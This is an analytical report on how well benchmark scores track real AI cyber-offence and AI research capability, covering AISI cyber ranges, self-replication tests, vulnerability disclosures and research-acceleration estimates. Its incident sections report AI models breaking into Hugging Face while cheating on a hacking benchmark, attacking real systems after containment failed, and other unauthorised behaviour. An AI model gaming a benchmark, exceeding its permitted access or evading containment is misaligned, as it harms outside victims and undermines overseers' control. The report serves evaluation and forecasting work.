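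Using real systems makes it harder to measure a trend, because a challenge becomes easier when someone publishes the flaw it depends on and harder when developers repair it. Irregular therefore compares models only if they ran on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Forecasters could measure a trend if testers reran older models alongside each new one, but not by plotting the published scores against time.

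In early runs, models solved some challenges outright and found previously unknown flaws in several real systems. One model combined several flaws to reach private information on a phone. According to Irregular, successive generations of models from different developers made measurable gains.

### Task lengths and a 32-step attack

AISI tracks progress with 80% time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

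The earlier acceleration does not depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest models' horizons are much less certain because only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a computing budget that AISI considers low. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

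AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can link many steps into one attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover.

| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
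| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

Progress looks more sudden when measured by complete attacks than by average steps. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, average steps rose by about a third, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten attempts. The newer version succeeded in six of ten, so a score published under a model's name can soon be out of date. Chance could explain that increase, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The first version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

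Both ranges were easier than many real targets. AISI says they "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". Models also faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

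### A harder network

AISI has since built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in an attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

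The network took five months to design and build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a solution as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor. The models worked without human help, formed and tested hypotheses, and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off some security features for technical reasons and disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they had no login details. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations today.

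AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). With better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide, the models might do better on this network than they did in the exercise. They might also do worse if a security team were watching.

A change from no successes to complete success on one network also does not show how much the models improved. A model may fail every time because of a single obstacle, and a small gain in skill could be enough to get past it. The same two generations look much closer together on shorter tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

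| Short challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The first two scores had little or no room left to rise, so they probably understate the improvement. The evasion score had plenty of room to rise but barely changed. This is only one comparison between two models from the same developer, but it covers evasion, the skill that an exercise without defenders doesn't test. If evasion keeps lagging, scores on undefended networks will overstate how fast models are becoming dangerous to defended organisations.

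Irregular found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. OpenAI also refers to hardened systems in defining its Critical cybersecurity threshold, and AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The three organisations may mean different things by the word, so a success against one "hardened" system does not necessarily mean that a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold.

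### Self-replication tests

AISI also tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without permission. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still judged at the time that models were unlikely to manage to copy themselves in real conditions.

The two findings are compatible because the success rate covers simplified tasks in a controlled setting, whereas a real attempt would require a model to complete a whole series of tasks while people tried to stop it. Treating the score as a 60% chance of real self-replication would therefore be a serious mistake.

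But AISI made that judgement before it tested Claude Mythos Preview or the Astra models. Those models' results on simulated networks show progress at linking steps without human help, one of the abilities that separate tasks don't measure. That earlier judgement is therefore weak evidence about these models.

### Flaws in widely used software

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws before attackers did. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports Anthropic's claim that it and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month.

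The figures for open-source software better show how much checking such claims need. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. By 22 May, Anthropic's public record listed 1,726 as valid and 97 as repaired. The model was producing findings faster than people could check them, so the confirmed share, 7.5%, does not measure its accuracy.

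The confirmed flaws prove that the model can find real mistakes in software that people use, but not that it can carry out a successful attack. Irregular notes that people may set up the software so that the flawed code never runs, or that an attacker may have no way to reach it.

The number of publicly disclosed software flaws has also risen sharply. Software companies and researchers list flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts entries rated high or critical from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. In a later update, Epoch AI put the total at about 1,550 for June and about 2,500 for July. The highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490, roughly a fifth of July's.

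The rise in disclosures matches the test scores in direction and timing, but the scores could not have predicted its size. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the hacking time horizon would have grown by a little over half between April and July. That horizon is a task length, and nobody has established a rule for converting task length into a number of disclosures.

### Break-ins at real organisations

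In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. Irregular explains in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that people set the objectives and rough limits, while the AI system did most of the work of exploring networks, exploiting weaknesses and collecting data. The campaign is evidence that AI could carry out much of a real operation when skilled people directed it and built a harness around it. It provides little evidence about whether a model could have chosen the targets and run the campaign alone.

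The clearest evidence of autonomous skill comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI says that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had planted those flaws or told the models to attack Hugging Face.

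Sol later failed AISI's Zero Energy exercise every time, even though AISI had disabled Sol's safeguards. The unreleased model may have done the hardest part of the real attack, or the real systems may have been easier to break into. Either way, failing a very difficult exercise is poor evidence that a model could not take part in a real break-in.

Anthropic's models also compromised outside organisations' systems during evaluations, though the company says they did not find or exploit any complex flaws. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding, while testers had told the models they were in an offline simulation. These incidents show that models will attack real systems when containment fails, but they are weaker evidence of advanced skill.

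In the same article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 incidents of unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The author estimates that the true number is more than 80.

Criminals and other attackers also use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new.

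### Whether scores and real capability rose together

Test scores and real capability probably rose together for finding and exploiting software flaws. The models that improved most in exercises also found previously unknown flaws in real systems. The evidence is weaker for attacks on well-defended organisations, because the exercises omit the defenders and most of the real incidents have another explanation.

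Many of the attacks succeeded because their targets were weak. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes. A model that succeeds through such routes may be no more skilled than an ordinary criminal. But weak targets do not explain how models found previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face or in phones that kept their usual defences.

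AI that can breach only weakly defended networks is still dangerous. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, although he also says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The skill needed to cause harm therefore depends on the victim, and models may have passed the level needed for poorly protected victims some time ago.

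Human help matters most in the espionage campaign, which people directed, and in the search for software flaws, where people chose the software for Mythos Preview to examine and confirmed its findings. These events are therefore weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, but they are still relevant to danger because threat-relevant skill includes what a person can do with a model. AISI did not measure how much the models in Zero Energy could help a human attacker, so its scores don't cover that kind of danger. Zero Energy and the Hugging Face break-in are the best evidence that human help doesn't fully explain what the models did.

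More reporting could account for part of the rise in disclosures. Epoch AI says the rise is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find, but that growing interest in looking for them may also have contributed. Cyber Daily reports that much of the increase early in 2026 consisted of low-quality AI-generated reports, and that this changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch counts only serious flaws from 21 established organisations, which filters out many poor reports but cannot separate the effect of better models from that of people searching harder.

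Reporting delays also affect the incident counts. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a May break-in by one of its models, and OpenAI notified Australia of another break-in 84 days after it happened. A cluster of announcements in the autumn may therefore include break-ins from the spring. Forecasters should plot incidents by the date they happened, where developers disclose it.

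Wider deployment is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If more people use AI to search for flaws, they will find more flaws even if the models stay the same. Researchers could test this by giving an older model the same software, tools and amount of computing power as Mythos Preview and comparing how many valid flaws each found. The disclosure totals don't allow that comparison because the models, the number of users and the amount of searching all changed at once.

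Deployment may be the main reason for the autumn's attacks. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal access to commercial ones. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that, according to AISI's figures, models anyone can download trail the most advanced ones by four to six months. He expects open models to reach hacking skill comparable to Astra's during 2027. Attacks may therefore keep increasing for months even if the best scores stop rising, as more people gain access to skills that leading models already have.

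## AI research skill on test tasks and inside laboratories

Developers and safety researchers count automated AI research as dangerous, though it harms nobody directly, because it could speed up the development of every other dangerous skill, including those behind biological weapons and cyberattacks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the feedback loop behind this worry, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, or RSI. A company that can hand much of its coding and experimentation to its own model finishes the next model sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict such automation could compress many years of progress at the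 current rate into months.

AI companies use their own models for research every day and publish some records of the results, so forecasters can compare test scores with real work more directly in AI research than in biology.

### From faster tasks to faster research

The skill that matters is speeding up research as a whole, and success on individual tasks can rise a long way without producing it. Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, shows why. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

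overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would only double in speed, because the other half would take as long as before. A programming benchmark helps estimate how much AI speeds up one kind of work, but not how much of a researcher's week that work takes up. This calculation also assumes that working time is the limit. If researchers mostly wait for computing power to run their experiments, faster programming helps less.

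### Time horizons and the choice of tasks

Forecasts of automated AI research often start from METR's time horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The change altered the doubling time of the 50% horizon:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
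| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for the full period agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The figures since 2023 differ substantially. Doubling every 165 days means 4.6-fold growth in a year, compared with 6.9-fold for doubling every 131 days.

Both calculations used mostly the same models, so the difference comes mainly from the tasks. The new task set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which is a natural result of adding tasks without strict selection rules. A forecaster who compared an old estimate of the trend with a new one could therefore mistake the change in tasks for faster AI progress.

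Time horizons also depend on knowing how long people take to complete the tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that last eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin also objects that METR recruited a very small and biased sample.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on LessWrong in late November, estimated how much these problems matter. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. The re-analysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that few people had tried and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them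 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A constant factor of 2.3 moves the trend line without changing its slope. It equals about 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days it shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

The slope would still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because its times for those tasks would be too short for a typical programmer. This would understate the newest models' horizons the most, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. The post has not had formal peer review, and AI wrote almost all of its code, though the code is public.

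### Tasks that need judgement

METR released new evaluations on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. They reportedly double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the January estimates of 89 and 131 days, but the tasks have changed again, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed or sped up.

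Models did much worse on the new tasks that measure judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although press accounts of this result differ. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to deciding what research to do than to carrying it out, and the results suggest that time horizons overstate how much of a researcher's job models can do. The results do not yet show that judgement is improving more slowly, which would take data from several generations of models. If every model's designs are useless, the task would also miss early progress, because a model could improve considerably before producing anything useful.

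There is some evidence that the fastest progress has been confined to work that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused recent training on that benchmark's format, which gives models no external tools. The benchmark also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably.

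In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and had them attempt the complete projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. A benchmark that scored only whether the code worked would have missed this failure. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge work on their own question more harshly than other researchers would. Still, the result is consistent with METR's finding that models are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

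### Success rates inside OpenAI

Company records cover tasks that researchers needed done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for coding agents working without human help on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Real performance therefore rose a lot over the same months as benchmark scores, but results varied widely by kind of work. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October figures for broader categories of work, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

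Because success rates differ so much between types of task, the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers assign. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. With equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 52%. If researchers shift to 70% monitoring, it rises to 63%, although the agents have not improved at either. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may also assign tasks that are harder but would take a person just as long, which hides some of the agents' improvement.

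OpenAI could separate these effects by running the March model on the October tasks. This would also show how much of the gain came from spending more on each task. Some of the rise in success may come from larger computing budgets, which also raise benchmark scores. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from about $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile rose from about $11,000 to $23,000.

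### Naam's 33-fold gap

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that records like these contradict the trends in benchmark results. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Test scores imply that the models can handle much longer tasks, of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times his estimate) and six hours for Google (41 times). His OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

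Naam estimated those longer horizons, which nobody measured directly, using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The last measured value he gives is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This suggests that a good part of the gap depends on extrapolation, although 15 is not a corrected version of 33 because the comparison is between different models.

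Testers and companies also count human time differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are for its own experts, 16 minutes of their work could equal up to 160 minutes in METR's units. OpenAI's gap could then fall from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, and Google's to about fourfold.

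Different standards of success could explain the rest of the gap. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon shrank by a factor of about seven when its code had to meet the stricter standard of maintainers of real software projects. Together, expert working speed and stricter grading could therefore account for the whole gap. This has not been proven, because the factor of ten for working speed is the upper end of one estimate, and the factor of seven for grading comes from a single model on a narrow set of problems.

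Even if these differences explain the whole gap, Naam is right that a test horizon of nine hours doesn't mean a model can reliably do nine hours of an OpenAI researcher's work. He also calculates that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the length of real-world tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected test times and real times to differ.

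If the gap is constant and both horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work is five doublings, or about 20 months, behind the horizon on tests. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check from March to October. METR estimates horizons by assuming that success falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of human time increases. The same kind of curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using the middle of each band on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

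ln[p/(1 − p)] = u − v × log₂(human time)

Here p is the success rate, u sets the height of the curve and v is how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the task length at which p is 50% or 80% gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

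The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says. But the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so they are sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would more than double, to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% horizon would change only from 133 to 144 minutes. Naam may have had data on shorter tasks, which would make his estimate less sensitive than this one.

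An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. Suppose a share e of requests is impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken. Then

observed success = (1 − e) × success on workable tasks

If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it must succeed at all the others, and no improvement in the model could raise the 80% horizon. Naam adjusts for impossible requests, but their true share is uncertain and may have changed as researchers gave agents more work.

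The evidence that the gap is growing is therefore weaker than the evidence that it exists. His comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend would predict about one doubling. OpenAI also updated its method between its September and November reports, and Google has published data for only one period. Several more months of records made with the same method would test this much better, especially if OpenAI published the success rates for short tasks and the number of tasks in each band.

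### People working with AI

Unaided success matters less if people can quickly repair what agents get wrong. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take a person T hours, spends c hours checking the result, and redoes the task from scratch if it failed. With a success rate of p,

average time = c + (1 − p) × T

At OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, a three-hour task takes the researcher just under two hours on average if checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes. That is about 1.5 times as fast as working without the agent, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours and the agent slows the researcher down. The agent saves time on average only if checking takes less than 83 minutes. Checking may well take a long time in practice, because TechRadar reports that work that appears complete can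 contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

METR's developer trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up in 2026 suggests that newer models do speed developers up. The effect had become harder to measure by then, because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the follow-up would understate the speedup.

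Benchmark scores rose steadily throughout this period, so they were a poor guide to productivity in early 2025 and may have become a better one since. However, the trials measure how quickly developers finish individual tasks, and these developers were maintaining software, which is only part of AI research.

The 2025 result also gives a reason to distrust surveys. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier evidence that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

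OpenAI asked researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but can't establish how much faster the research is going.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A company could also measure whether its models are improving faster than before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

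Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main results. METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared its growth before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 / growth per year before

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

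Including more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders who follow only public releases may therefore detect an acceleration late. The ratio also depends on the index having equal steps, which Lewis disputes for Epoch AI's version.

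METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess is about 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Naam is more doubtful, noting that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

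Whether Anthropic has reached its own capability threshold depends on how much AI contributed to the speedup. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have protections in place that make its models harder to steal and let it monitor its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold of 2. With METR's upper figure of 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, believes, based on her reading of the report, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

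Readers have little chance of checking that conclusion. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR says much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so even the full report might not settle the question. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation.

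METR's findings and Naam's are compatible. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. An agent that can't reliably finish a long task alone can still save its users a lot of time, so AI could make research much faster even if its 80% horizon is short. OpenAI's records also come from a different company with different models.

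METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic mainly with benchmark scores, so the acceleration is weaker evidence than it first appears that such scores track real research skill. If Anthropic's models have become especially good at helping to train other models on work that a program can check, the index would speed up more than research in general. A more independent check would be whether the computing power Anthropic needs to reach a given level of performance is falling faster than before. METR had access to Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which bears directly on this.

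## What an imperfect link does to a forecast

Suppose a developer has fixed its capability threshold, so everyone agrees how much threat-relevant skill is too much. If a forecaster uses benchmark scores to estimate when a model will reach that threshold, the estimate will be off by a number of months that depends on what is wrong with the link between scores and skill, and on how far away the threshold is.

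### From an index to a date

The simplest link between a benchmark index and skill is a straight line:

skill = a + b × index + error

Here a sets the height of the line, b is the skill gained per index point, and the error is how far a particular model lies above or below the line. If the index is I₀ today and rises by g points a year, it will be I₀ + g × t after t years. Setting skill equal to the threshold S and solving for t gives the time until models cross it:

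t = [(S − a − error)/b − I₀] / g

A model exactly on the line reaches the threshold S at an index value of (S − a)/b. The wait in years is the gap between the current index value and that value, divided by the index's yearly growth.

The numbers in this example are invented. The index is 167 and grows by 15 points a year. The threshold matches an index of 190, so models need 23 more points to reach it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

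| Assumption | Calculation | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The link and the growth rate hold | 23 / 15 | 1.5 years |
| Beyond today's level, each index point brings only 0.7 times as much skill | 23 / (0.7 × 15) | 2.2 years |
| Poor elicitation hides 8 points | (23 − 8) / 15 | 1.0 year |
| The index starts to grow twice as fast | 23 / 30 | 0.8 years |

Hidden points shift the level, which moves the forecast date by a fixed amount. Eight hidden points bring it forward by about six months, whether the threshold is 23 points away or 60. A smaller gain in skill per point distorts the trend, which delays the date more when the threshold is further away. It adds eight months to the 23-point forecast but lengthens the 60-point forecast from 4 years to 5.7.

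The growth rate has changed before. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Uncertainty about growth also spreads the possible dates further on the late side than on the early side, because g is in the denominator. Compared with growth of 15 points a year, the threshold arrives nine months later if growth is 10 points and five months earlier if it is 20.

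Even today's index value is uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress.

### What a correlation is worth in months

Researchers usually report the strength of a link as a correlation, r, which forecasters can convert into time. If the models' index scores have a standard deviation of s points, the scatter around the line, measured in index points, is

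leftover error = s × √(1 − r²) / r

The square root gives the share of the spread in skill that the index does not explain, and dividing by r converts it into index points. With a correlation of 0.9 and an invented spread of 12 points, the leftover error has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, or between four and five months at 15 points a year. About one model in twenty would therefore be more than nine months away from the date its index implies.

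A weaker correlation costs much more. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If an index predicted a dangerous skill only that well, the leftover error would be about 11 points, or nine months. (The conversion is only approximate for rank correlations.)

The correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. A 5.8-point scatter gives a correlation of 0.9 among models spread by 12 points, but only 0.57 among models spread by 4 points. Two researchers could therefore report very different correlations even if their indexes were equally accurate.

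A high correlation across past models does not show that b will stay the same, because it describes only models below the threshold. Suppose that from today each index point brings only 0.7 times as much skill. After a year, models would be 4.5 index points behind the old line, which is less than the ordinary scatter of 5.8 points. The shortfall would take almost 16 months to match that scatter, and by then the forecaster would expect models to reach the threshold within three months.

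Time horizons have the same weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's data with a model that scores each AI system's ability from the tasks it solved. These scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.996. But the longest tasks are only about 30 hours, and the paper's curve relating difficulty to length beyond one day is explicitly hypothetical. The near-perfect fit is therefore no evidence of whether a two-week task is twice or ten times as hard as a one-week task.

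### Small gains per step and completed attacks

A smooth rise in scores can hide a steep rise in completed attacks, because many attacks succeed only if every step does. If an attack has n independent steps, each with a chance p of success, and one failure ends it, then

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

If the model notices and repairs a share q of its failures, its effective success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × q. The table applies this formula to 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

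| Success per step | No recovery | Repairs half its failures | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 19% | 72.5% |
| 97% | 37.7% | 62% | 91% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 85% | 97% |

On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, going from 90% to 97% takes about as much extra ability as going from 97% to 99%. On a test of single steps, progress would appear to slow, with a gain of 7 points and then 2. But if the model couldn't recover from a failed step, the share of attacks it completed would rise by about 35 points each time.

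A model's ability to recover from mistakes can matter as much as its reliability. A model that gets 90% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and fixes none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A benchmark that scores single steps measures only reliability, so a forecaster who relied on it could predict that models will reach the threshold later than they actually do. Recovery would help less in an attack on a defended network, where a failed step may alert someone who stops the attack.

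AISI's results allow a rough check of the formula. If the first failure ends an attempt, Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step, and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies about 98%. At those rates, the models should have completed about 21% and 46% of their attempts, but they completed none of ten and three of ten. The gap could be chance, given so few attempts, but it would also appear if a few steps were much harder than the rest. The date being forecast would then depend on progress on those steps, and the average number of steps would be a poor guide to it.

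### How forecasts by proxy have done

Researchers have tested whether some benchmark scores predict others, but nobody has tested a forecast of when models would cross a real danger threshold, which is harder.

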